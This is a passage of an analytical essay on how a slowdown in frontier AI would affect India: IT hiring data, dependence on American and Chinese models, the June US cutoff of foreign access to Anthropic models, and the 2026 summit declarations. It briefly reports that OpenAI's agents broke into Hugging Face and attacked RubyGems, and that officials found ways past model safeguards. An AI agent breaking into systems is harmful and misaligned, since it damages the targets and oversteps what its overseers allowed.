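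The latest headcounts are better than the revenue figures would suggest. The five largest firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The comparison makes 2026 look better than it was, because TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before. The 2026 additions also increased the five firms' combined workforce, which is well over a million, by only about 1%. TCS alone employs 598,056 people, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026).

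Other counts show a decline. The staffing company Xpheno found that headcount at major technology companies fell by 3% in 2026, according to Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026). Xpheno looked at IT and engineering staff, which may explain part of the difference. Jungco (2026) reported in *AI Jobs Rise 16% in India’s IT Sector as Overall Listings Fall* that IT listings on the job site Naukri were 3% lower in June than a year earlier, while listings for AI roles were 16% higher.

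### Has AI already reduced hiring?

Probably, though nobody has measured well by how much.

The largest survey is also the most reassuring. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs*, a report from the Delhi think tank ICRIER, questioned 651 managers and other staff at IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 65% said their firm was hiring fewer people since it adopted AI, and 24% said it was hiring more. Beginners did worst:

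| Level | Employment fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% | 82% | 4% |

Mishra and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence of large-scale job losses. To their surprise, demand had risen most for the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. They think AI makes these workers more productive and therefore more worth hiring. But they acknowledge that the high demand may have come first, with firms introducing AI soonest where they already had more work than they could handle.

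OpenAI supported the study and sells the tools it examines, which is a reason for caution about the conclusions, although the hiring figures do not reflect well on AI. The age of the data is a bigger weakness. The claim that total employment kept growing rests largely on official figures showing that jobs in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million to 5.2 million between 2021-22 and 2023-24, when few firms were using AI agents that could finish a programming task by themselves.

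*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* uses company records for 13 listed firms from 2010 to 2025. It scores each firm on how much of its work language models could do, then compares how hiring changed after 2022 at high-scoring and low-scoring firms. Annual net hiring fell from 8.3% of staff to 3.1% at the high-scoring firms but stayed near 7.7% at the low-scoring ones, which do engineering research and development.

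That apparently large effect nearly disappears in the full statistical model, where a typical increase in exposure reduces hiring growth by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. With only the better-quality data, the reduction is about 4 points and statistically significant. This evidence is weak because the estimate changes tenfold with the choice of data and 13 firms is a very small sample. The exposed firms had also hired heavily in the pandemic boom (TCS took on about 100,000 freshers in 2021-22) and would have cut back afterwards in any case.

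The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses a much larger sample, a database of 28 million job postings, to compare occupations across the region before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to machine operators. Postings for software developers and accountants also fell, while those for lawyers and teachers, whose work still needs a person, kept pace with jobs less exposed to AI.

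The speed of that fall casts a little doubt on AI as the cause. It began immediately, when the chatbot was only weeks old and few companies could have reorganised around it. American interest rates had been rising since the spring of 2022, and this was shrinking technology budgets. Comparing occupations does not rule out this explanation, because higher rates would hit programmers harder than teachers or machine operators.

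In *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026), Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, shows that India's outsourcing sector adopted AI rapidly and hired less while its exports surged. A simple slump would not explain this, because exports would normally weaken along with hiring. Firms were probably getting more out of each worker, and AI is an obvious possible reason.

Demand for the large firms' services has been weak for other reasons as well. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical trouble alongside AI's pressure on prices.

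The evidence also conflicts on who is losing out. Neeti Sharma of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs are concentrated among people with five to twelve years' experience in manual testing, application maintenance and technical support. Freshers made up 60% to 65% of the five largest firms' net hiring. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite, but about three quarters of their respondents worked at firms or offices with at most 1,000 employees. Large firms may still want cheap beginners they can train, while smaller ones may be giving beginners' tasks to AI.

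*India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the growth in Indian employment since 2018 was in farm self-employment and low-skill work, so a software tester who loses a job in Pune has few equally good ones to move to.

### "Shorted by AI"

Some Western commentators have suggested that India could become the first country to be "shorted by AI", meaning that investors would bet against it because its best-known industry, software services, sells work that AI will make cheap. Lan discusses the phrase but concedes that it is "not a rigorous conclusion based on hard data".

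Shares in the 15 Indian software services firms that BNP Paribas covers had lost about 23% in 2026 before the firms' autumn results. They rose by a median of 5% afterwards, recovering only part of the loss. The firms now expect demand to recover in the financial year that starts in April 2027.

The evidence from jobs is much weaker. Lan cites Nasscom data showing a net loss of 1,427 jobs in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.03% of the industry's workforce. The five largest firms have since added eleven times as many. Lan argues more convincingly that the money from export growth has gone largely into profits and payments to shareholders, when firms could have spent more of it on adapting to AI.

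Raychaudhuri (2026), in *Is India Asia's ultimate 'anti-AI' trade?*, presents India as a supposed loser from AI that became an unlikely haven for investors as Asia's boom in AI shares cooled. SBI Funds made a similar case in the autumn, when Korean shares fell and Indian shares rose.

Both views can be right, because they concern different shares. An investor who wants to avoid AI can buy shares in an Indian bank or soap maker instead of TCS. A slowdown might help both kinds of shares, by making the threat to software firms look more distant and by moving money out of AI shares and into others. But if the slowdown set off a financial crisis in the US, American clients would cut their technology budgets, and Indian software firms would suffer regardless of what AI could do.

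### What more time would change

Indian officials have mostly discussed jobs and the pace of frontier AI separately, so the argument that a slowdown would give software workers time is an inference from how the industry works. Mishra and colleagues come close to stating its main premise. They expect AI to reduce staff in some departments at first, then lower prices, which would bring in more customers and eventually create more jobs. But they warn that the outcome could differ if firms adopt AI exceptionally fast or the technology improves dramatically. If a new generation of models arrives before customers have responded to the last one, the industry could keep cutting staff without reaching the later job gains.

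A slowdown would not protect the jobs most at risk now. Released models can already do much routine testing, maintenance and first-line support, and many clients have yet to use them fully. IANS reported that in the spring quarter of 2026, clients wanted measurable results, rules for oversight and better data before they would commit to large AI projects. As they solve these problems, they will need fewer hours of routine work even if nobody trains another frontier model. Entry-level tasks, which Jha argues are how programmers learn their trade, would also keep disappearing.

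More time would help with work that current models do unreliably, such as redesigning a bank's old systems or deciding what a client needs. Firms hope to move their staff into this work, so the speed of retraining matters.

AI training is slow at present. In the ICRIER survey, 39% of respondents said that less than a tenth of their workforce had received any in the past year, 48% said between 10% and 25%, and only 4% said more than half. At these rates, a firm in the 10% to 25% group would need four to ten years to train everybody once. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would let it train another 10% to 50% of its staff, which is useful but a long way from the whole workforce.

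Even these figures probably overstate progress, since "AI training" can mean a course that lasts one afternoon. Turning a manual tester into a security engineer could easily take a year or more. An article in The Federal proposes flexible master's and doctoral programmes in AI for people already in work, and a part-time master's usually takes at least two years. Firms would struggle to go much faster, because 70% of respondents said they could not find people with the necessary skills and 68% cited high costs and uncertain returns.

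Slower development of frontier AI would improve the returns on training. Firms most often teach prompt engineering, which means writing good instructions for a model, along with other uses of generative AI. Much of prompt engineering concerns the quirks of particular models, so a new release can make that knowledge obsolete. If models changed less often, a course would stay useful for longer, and firms would have more reason to pay for it.

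A slowdown would also give firms more time to renegotiate their contracts. Large outsourcing contracts commonly run for three to five years, so only a fifth to a third come up for renewal each year. With two extra years, a firm could renegotiate perhaps half of its business and move from charging for hours to charging for results, such as a fixed fee for each insurance claim processed. The firm could then keep part of what AI saves, but it would also carry more of the risk, since a price that looks safe today could be far too high once a better model lets a competitor do the same work for half the cost. Slower progress would make such prices easier to set.

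With about 280 million young South Asians reaching working age over the next 10 to 15 years, Ohnsorge wants governments to "roll this out quickly", as Rediff's *World Bank* (2026) quotes her. She is referring to the adoption of AI by firms, which could go ahead with existing models even if the frontier companies slowed down.

The harder objection to a slowdown is that software firms might waste the extra time. They have known about coding assistants since at least 2022, but most have trained only a small part of their staff. If a slowdown made the threat look more distant, some would probably train even fewer people and pay higher dividends. Workers would gain most if the government or the firms' clients made retraining a condition of benefits such as tax relief or longer contracts.

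## India's reliance on AI models made abroad

Indian software firms teach their staff to use models made mostly by American companies, and more than 100 million Indians use an American company's assistant every week. A slowdown would affect these users through what the companies choose to sell. The companies could train new models more slowly but keep releasing them, or keep training at full speed but release less. Governments could also stop them from selling to foreigners. Of these changes, only slower training is likely to narrow the gap between India and the frontier.

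### Who uses foreign models

India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, including the US. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said in November that the number had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Singh gave no total, but OpenAI had put it at more than 100 million in February, according to *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). If the January figure was close to that, India now has roughly 200 million weekly users, about one person in seven. OpenAI still finds it hard to turn them into paying subscribers.

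Figures for other American assistants are older. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 ranked India second to the US in use of Claude, with 7.2% of the world total. More than half of India's use was for programming.

A business depends more heavily on an AI model than a student does when its software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). A student who loses ChatGPT can open Google's Gemini instead, but the business has to adapt and retest its software before it can switch. Singh said Indian business customers were moving from trials to everyday use of models through APIs. OpenAI may also soon make an announcement involving UPI, the system Indians use for most digital payments.

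Public institutions use foreign models too. OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences to Indian institutions, Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*. The recipients include AIIMS New Delhi, a large public hospital and medical college, and the Indian Institutes of Management in Ahmedabad and Indore. These licences don't yet make the institutions very dependent on OpenAI, since AIIMS, for example, can still treat patients without ChatGPT. But the IT ministry has larger plans. In June its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, discussed building models such as Claude into India's digital infrastructure for uses including healthcare and agriculture, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

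Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, estimates that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). Kumar has a reason to stress the imports because he sells a domestic alternative, but the usage figures make his claim credible.

### Slower training and held releases

Suppose the frontier companies release each model to Indians and Americans alike three months after finishing it. Indian users would then be three months behind the best existing models. The table shows how far behind they would be after a year under different policies, measured in months of progress at normal speed.

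| Policy for one year | Indian users' distance from the best models | Their distance from American users |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3 months | 0 |
| Companies train at half speed and release as usual | 1.5 months | 0 |
| Companies train at full speed and release nothing new | 15 months | 0 |
| Companies train at full speed and release new models only to Americans | 15 months | 12 months |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other numbers. When companies train more slowly, they make less progress during the three months that customers wait, so the customers are less far behind. The models that Indian developers are trying to match would also improve more slowly. The drawback is that Indian users, like everyone else, would have weaker models at the end of the year than they would have had otherwise.

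In November, Anthropic postponed its next main training run to January, a small example of slower training. The six-week delay is too short for most Indian customers to notice.

At the same time, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Its existing models stayed on sale, so Indian customers lost no access that day. The longer such a hold lasts, the greater the disadvantage to customers, because the company can use the new model while they can't. If a hold lasted six months, Anthropic could use the model for more than five of them to help build its successor, even after the 14-day wait it has promised.

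India also benefits when a company delays a model's release. Criminals who would use a poorly filtered model against an Indian hospital have to wait too, which gives the hospital time to repair its systems. A few months' delay for testing therefore seems reasonable. Delays would be harder to justify if companies got used to keeping their best models for themselves, so India has good reason to ask that any long hold on release also limit the company's internal use of the model.

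### The American cutoff in June

Restricting only foreigners' access to new AI models would hurt India more than withholding the models from everyone, because India's competitors would still have them. An Indian software firm can manage without a new model that nobody has, but it would struggle to win a contract against an American firm whose programmers had been using that model for a year.

India has already seen such a restriction. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for foreigners, after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered foreign nationals inside the country as well as abroad, so its terms barred Indians working in the US on visas from using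 the models.

Indian organisations had felt no direct effect by the day after the US order blocking access to the models, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), though the experts called the order a wake-up call. The models were three days old, so few firms can have built anything important on them. The same order would have been far more disruptive a year after their release.

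Politicians and technologists reacted quickly. Tejasvi Surya, a member of Parliament who heads the ruling party's youth wing, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). Others proposed a fund of $5 billion a year or urged India to embrace open-source models (Stan, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, 2026). The fund would spend more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget every year. The government began to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

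India also turned to diplomacy. In Washington later that month, Krishnan asked for protection against abrupt cutoffs, and the Indian side said afterwards that the US had pledged continued access (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). The US then let Anthropic restore limited access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

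A promise not to cut India off abruptly has some value, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply the next model. In September, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Britain is a close American ally, and its institute had been testing leading companies' models before release, so India could hardly expect to get new models sooner than Britain.

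The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim for an American government, but it delays partners in finding their own weaknesses. A Mumbai bank without access to Mythos 5.1 has to guess what the model could find in the bank's software, which makes it harder to meet the central bank's demand for risk assessments.

The Trump administration has since reversed its request about the British institute, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Access to American models had therefore changed at least three times in four months. The reversal was good news for Britain, but an Indian hospital choosing a supplier for the next five years may care more about how often the policy changed.

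### China's draft export controls

Nobody can recall Chinese open-weight models once they are released, so they look like a way around this uncertainty. But on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Indian companies can therefore keep the Chinese models they have, but they are less sure of getting future ones, because a developer that needs a licence to publish a model may publish it later or not at all.

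The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but those requests would normally go to servers outside India. Krishnan said in November that Indian government departments use open-weight models so that "the data does not leak out of the country". If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models and only sold access to them, India could still use them, but normally only by sending data abroad, which its government wants to avoid.

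### Sarvam's Token Factory

A month after China published the draft, Sarvam made Chinese models easier for Indians to use. On 17 November it opened Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on chips in India and charges by the token. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 4 and five Chinese models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro and two versions of GLM 5.3.

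Token Factory stores parts of earlier prompts to avoid processing the same text twice, and it adjusts the number of chips to match demand. Its API is compatible with OpenAI's, so a firm whose software calls an OpenAI model can switch by changing the request address and model name, although it would still need to test whether the new model does the job. This makes the service a useful fallback if the US restricts access again.

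India already relies heavily on AI models made abroad. Sarvam serves more than 450 billion tokens a day on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). If India uses three trillion tokens a day and all of Sarvam's customers are Indian, that is about 15% of the country's use.

Critics attacked Sarvam online because it had become the best-known advocate of Indian independence in AI and had trained its own model on subsidised chips. The timing made the criticism worse, because Raghavan, its other co-founder, gave his "digital colony" warning on the day Token Factory opened, as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported.

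The founders replied that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the new service, that selling tokens would help fund expensive model-building, and that customers' data would stay in India. Raghavan argues that Indians who use models on foreign servers give the models' owners their data as well as paying for tokens. Running DeepSeek's model in India addresses that complaint, but it leaves India dependent on DeepSeek for the next version.

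On 25 November, Krishnan said the ministry saw no misuse of its support. He relied on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on users' experience, which is weaker evidence than an audit. Separate chips don't entirely settle the matter either, because Sarvam got a 40% discount on the compute it used for training and could spend the savings on something else. But this is true of any subsidy to a company with more than one business, and Krishnan was right that AI companies need revenue.

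Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, blame the policy that shaped Sarvam's choices. They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised compute up to 8 October. Builders of foundation models (large general-purpose models) received 16 of these approvals and about 83% of the money (10.58 billion of 12.75 billion rupees). Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, and some got only 18 rupees. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan want the state to support many firms at every layer of the industry, including chips, security products and the business of running models, and to accept that some will fail.

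Their figures support a defence of India's researchers more strongly than one of Sarvam, which belongs to the group that got most of the money. A better defence of Sarvam is that the subsidy helps a company train a model but not find customers for it. Sarvam's model is good at Indian languages but far behind the Chinese ones at programming, so a business that wants a coding agent will choose a different model. The government could have given Sarvam more choice by ordering large amounts of translation or speech work from its models.

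Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also question the promise that data will be safe if it stays in India. Underground markets now sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that run AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. Some contain passwords for software systems or the internet addresses of banks' core computers. An Indian provider can lose such data as easily as an American one, and India has no mature security standard that customers could use to compare providers.

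### Srinivasan and Ahluwalia on sovereignty

The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan defines sovereignty in a way that makes Token Factory look fairly good. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026), he rejects the idea that India must either build a frontier model or remain a customer forever. He thinks India should be a country that "cannot be switched off", meaning that its hospitals, farm advice and courts should keep working when a price, a licence or an embargo changes, or when an investment bubble bursts. In his view, India need not own all of its AI technology, only enough of each layer that no decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley can stop these services.

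Srinivasan would begin with predictive AI, the older methods that forecast demand, plan routes and score loans. They are cheap, and a slowdown in frontier AI would hardly affect them. He also wants small and open models adapted to India, applications in public services, selective investment in computing power, and independent safety tests under Indian conditions. By 2030 he would like India to have at least two credible sovereign models, a thriving export industry in AI services, and tested fallbacks for critical services.

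The fallbacks are the most useful part of the plan, and India could start on them now. A hospital could turn off its foreign model for a day and record which tasks stopped. An Indian model may already be good enough for translation. The best substitute for programming that India can run itself is probably Chinese. Chips are a harder problem, but an embargo on them would take effect slowly because those already in India would keep running for years, whereas an order like the one in June stops an API at once.

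In *Why India’s Sovereign AI Requires Global Collaborations* (2026), Sanjeev Ahluwalia puts more weight on foreign partners, which he thinks India needs even for sovereign AI. He notes that about 40% of workers are still in the agricultural economy, and he expects politics to constrain farm reform until that share falls below 20%. India therefore has many urgent uses for its money besides duplicating the work of American chipmakers and AI companies. Partners are also investing in India. OpenAI and the Tata group plan to start with 100 MW of data-centre capacity, which could grow to 1 GW.

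Data centres in India don't guarantee access to the models they host. The June order applied according to the user's nationality, regardless of where the server was. Foreign partners can supply what India lacks, but India needs terms that still hold when a partner's government changes its policy.

During a slowdown in training, Srinivasan's approach would have India adapt open models and test fallbacks, which would go out of date more slowly than usual. Ahluwalia's approach would have India negotiate, for example to get new models on the same day as American customers or to take part in testing them. If companies held back releases or governments restricted access, Srinivasan's fallbacks would keep services running but fall further behind the newest models every month, and only an agreement with a supplier could close that gap. India should probably build the fallbacks first, because it can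 do so without anyone's permission and its negotiators could hold out for better terms if a cutoff would no longer close a hospital's records office.

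## What India's two 2026 summits said about AI

India hosted two summits in 2026 at which governments agreed on texts about AI. The AI Impact Summit in February brought governments and AI companies from around the world to New Delhi. In September the city hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of ten emerging economies: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders adopted their declaration on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay.

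### The two declarations

The February declaration is short and deals only with AI. The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the US, China, Russia and Britain, along with the European Union and a UN farming agency. Vikaspedia, the Indian government's information portal, gives a total of 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, so a few others may have joined later.

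The BRICS declaration has 140 paragraphs. Palestine, Cuba and trade in local currencies stood out in Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026). The leaders called for international cooperation to keep AI "safe, secure, inclusive and reliable", in the words of Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026).

| | AI Impact Summit, February | BRICS, September |
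|---|---|---|
| Access | Affordable AI resources for all countries | Access to AI, particularly for the Global South |
| Development | Wide adoption, training, AI in science | Economic growth, sustainable development, digital skills |
| Safety | Security of AI systems, mainly through voluntary measures by industry | Safe, secure and reliable AI as a shared aim |
| Cooperation | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and experience | International cooperation on AI |
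| Legally binding | No | No |
| Limits on frontier development | None | None |

The February text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The countries did not even commit themselves to most of the voluntary schemes. For example, they "take note of" a charter on spreading AI resources, a phrase that expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN usage. The section on security recommends policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest", which would be compatible with almost any rule or with having no rules.

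At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries including India, the US and China agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the third, in Paris in 2025, the US and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Both signed India's, probably in part because it required so little of them.

BRICS leaders did somewhat better on safety, because they named it as an aim and acknowledged that AI carries risks. But BRICS has no founding treaty and no court, so its declarations are political promises. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said at the close that members had to turn their resolutions into "concrete results", according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026). It would be hard to tell whether they had done so for AI, since a government can claim to support safe and inclusive AI whatever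 its companies build.

### Why access came first

The February summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune, 2026). Most of the countries that endorsed its declaration, such as Bhutan, Fiji and Rwanda, have no company near the frontier of AI. Their governments can expect quicker benefits from cheaper AI than from limits on models that other countries make.

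Many people in these countries also see the concentration of AI as the main problem. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complained that AI capability remains concentrated in "a few countries and firms", which widens the digital divide. People who hold this view will probably distrust a slowdown designed by those same firms, but they might support one that came with wider access to existing models.

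India also wanted investment. Vaishnaw called the February summit a "grand success" and said it had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, NewsX (2026) reported. Fortune's headline put the boost at $200 billion. Investment on either scale helps explain the declaration, because a host that wants Google and Microsoft to build data centres is unlikely to spend the same week proposing limits on what they may train.

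Promoting wider access to AI also suited India's diplomacy. According to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), India used its summit to propose a path for AI between Washington and Beijing. Wider access is easy to promote from that position, because American companies want to sell AI to poorer countries and China wants to give some of it away. Calling for limits on frontier AI would have meant asking both powers for concessions they did not want to make.

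### What China offered

At the BRICS summit on Saturday, Xi Jinping suggested an initiative on using AI in industry, and on Sunday he offered to lead the creation of open-source AI for the group, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). That offer was the first point in a five-point plan that also covered trade zones, a cloud platform, smart factories and engineer training. China would support a BRICS open-source community, cooperate with members on large language models and run training courses, according to Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (The Pioneer, 2026).

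Xi also invited members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body of nearly 30 countries that Beijing set up. He presented open-source AI as an alternative to closed American models, but the declaration did not explicitly endorse his plan, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report.

*BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (Jagran, 2026) reported that India had not responded to China's plan by 13 September. Analysts in China's Global Times said the two countries shared interests in AI applications and open-source technology but needed more political trust (Deng, 2026, *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*). India had little reason to hurry, because its companies can already download Chinese open-weight models without joining the Chinese-led body. The plan would mainly add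 training and joint work on new models. Joining could also annoy the United States, on which India depends for chips and for the closed models its software firms use.

Another reason for caution was that China was considering restrictions on its own models when Xi made the offer, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*. China's draft export controls followed a month later, so BRICS members could not be sure that the community would get the best Chinese models.

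Xi's offer is also hard to reconcile with a slowdown. BRICS countries could widen access without adding much danger if they shared only models well behind the frontier. But if they shared the strongest models, no government could withdraw one after discovering that it was good at hacking banks. Countries that want both open models and limits on dangerous ones would need to agree on pre-release tests, which the September declaration does not provide for.

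### Amodei's complaint about the February summit

Amodei attended the February summit and later called it "extremely disorganised" in an interview. He said the organisers had rearranged the executives at the last minute, then "ordered us all to hold hands" for a photograph. Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?*, published in June, described the quarrel over his remarks between Congress, the main opposition party, and the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The magazine also asked whether India had the infrastructure to match its ambitions. Experts it cited thought that leadership in AI depended on research and computing power, not on events.

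The experts were right, but running a good summit and building data centres are different jobs, and a chaotic photograph is poor evidence about India's engineers or its policy. Amodei complained about the stage management, but he could have made a more serious complaint about the declaration, which the governments of the leading AI countries had endorsed even though it did not mention the risks that worried him. His remarks probably did little to win support in New Delhi for the plan he published in September.

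### Did BRICS miss the moment?

Two days after the BRICS leaders adopted their declaration, MK accused them in The Pioneer of discussing how societies could adopt AI while the companies building it warned that development had become reckless. He wanted India to seek a limited agreement on the pace of AI development with the countries at its frontier.

Criticising the BRICS leaders for ignoring Amodei's essay is unfair. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) appeared at 4.40 pm in New Delhi, which was 4.10 am in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. Unless Anthropic published in the middle of the night, the leaders had adopted the declaration before the essay came out. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay later still.

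The charge is stronger if the moment began in July. By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and employees of the leading companies had published their open letter. On 11 September, the day before the declaration, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. BRICS governments had about six weeks between the employees' letter and the summit, which was enough time to draft a paragraph on break-ins by AI agents.

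It is hard to get ten governments to agree on a declaration. In May, BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of differences over the Middle East, so India issued a *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) instead. In September, negotiators again had to settle differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates. These disputes put the whole declaration at risk, so India had good reason to leave the AI passages alone once everyone had accepted them.

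Those passages had probably taken shape long before. In the text published by El Ciudadano as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders welcomed more than 400 preparatory meetings in thirty Indian cities. NDTV (2026) reported that the ministers' statement in May had already welcomed India's AI summit and committed members to carry out their 2025 statement on AI governance. The February declaration was also settled early, since the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that European delegations had a revised draft nine days before its adoption. A BRICS member that wanted restraint on frontier AI would have done best to raise it in the spring.

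South Africa did propose something close to it, though only at the summit itself. President Cyril Ramaphosa asked BRICS to set up an international mechanism for "the independent scientific evaluation of AI". He wanted it to come with principles of human control, mandatory reports of serious incidents and "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He also asked for investment in developing countries' own AI.

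Ramaphosa's first three requests resemble the outside checks in Amodei's plan. He did not ask anyone to slow down, but his last request could slow development if companies had to finish the safeguards before building a more capable model. South Africa is the only BRICS member missing from the official list of countries that endorsed the February declaration, so India could not have predicted South Africa's September proposal from that list alone.

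Ramaphosa's plan pairs safeguards with investment, which also addresses the usual objection that restraint would keep poor countries behind. India could have taken it up without changing its position on Indian research. A group that includes China could have asked officials, in just a sentence or two, to report back on the idea within a year.

### What a declaration can do

A sentence in a declaration would not have slowed any training run, because BRICS has no inspectors and no authority over the American frontier companies. China is the only member with companies at or near the frontier, so it would have borne nearly all the burden of a limit agreed within the group.

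Still, declarations can lead to work that matters later. After Bletchley Park, governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the levels of risk at which they would not develop or deploy a model. These promises were voluntary, but outsiders could at least check whether the companies had published their limits. The September declaration contained no similar promise that outsiders could check.

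The most valuable statement BRICS could have made on AI was one, signed by Xi and nine other leaders, that the strongest models need independent tests and possibly limits. Opponents of a slowdown in the US argue that China would carry on regardless, and such a statement would have made this argument a little harder to use. It would not have proved that China would comply, and Trump might have ignored it. But Amodei's third step depends on coordination with authoritarian governments, and India was hosting one of them on the day he called for that coordination.

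February was arguably the better opportunity. The US and China both endorsed that declaration, and the heads of frontier companies were in the city. India could hardly have brokered a slowdown then, because the companies did not ask for one until nearly seven months later. But it could have proposed common tests for frontier models or a way for countries to share incident reports. Either would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

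### India's international statements since September

India's main message abroad did not change after the companies' calls to slow AI. Jaishankar warned of new divides at the UN in September. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that representatives of BRICS parliaments again backed equitable access to AI for the Global South on 27 October. Vaishnaw went further on safety that month by calling for shared principles of evaluation. His proposal came close to one Ramaphosa had made in New Delhi six weeks earlier, though Vaishnaw addressed the leading AI countries and Ramaphosa wanted BRICS to do the work.

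The UN would be a natural place to combine the two ideas. In their 2025 statement, BRICS leaders wanted AI governance "with the United Nations at its core" and warned that a growing number of separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities. The White House accord and the US-China dialogue are two such initiatives, and India is not part of either.

The UN has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in New York in 2027. The panel is meant to assess published research, so it doesn't replace the independent evaluation that Ramaphosa wanted. India could propose that the panel also receive incident reports and test results from frontier companies. This would give countries without frontier models a regular source of evidence, and India could propose it without first deciding whether to support a slowdown.

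China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host its next summit, according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). China is likely to return to AI governance there and to Xi's open-source plan. India can still block wording it dislikes, because BRICS works by consensus, but Chinese officials will write the first draft.

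## Commentators who say India should help slow AI

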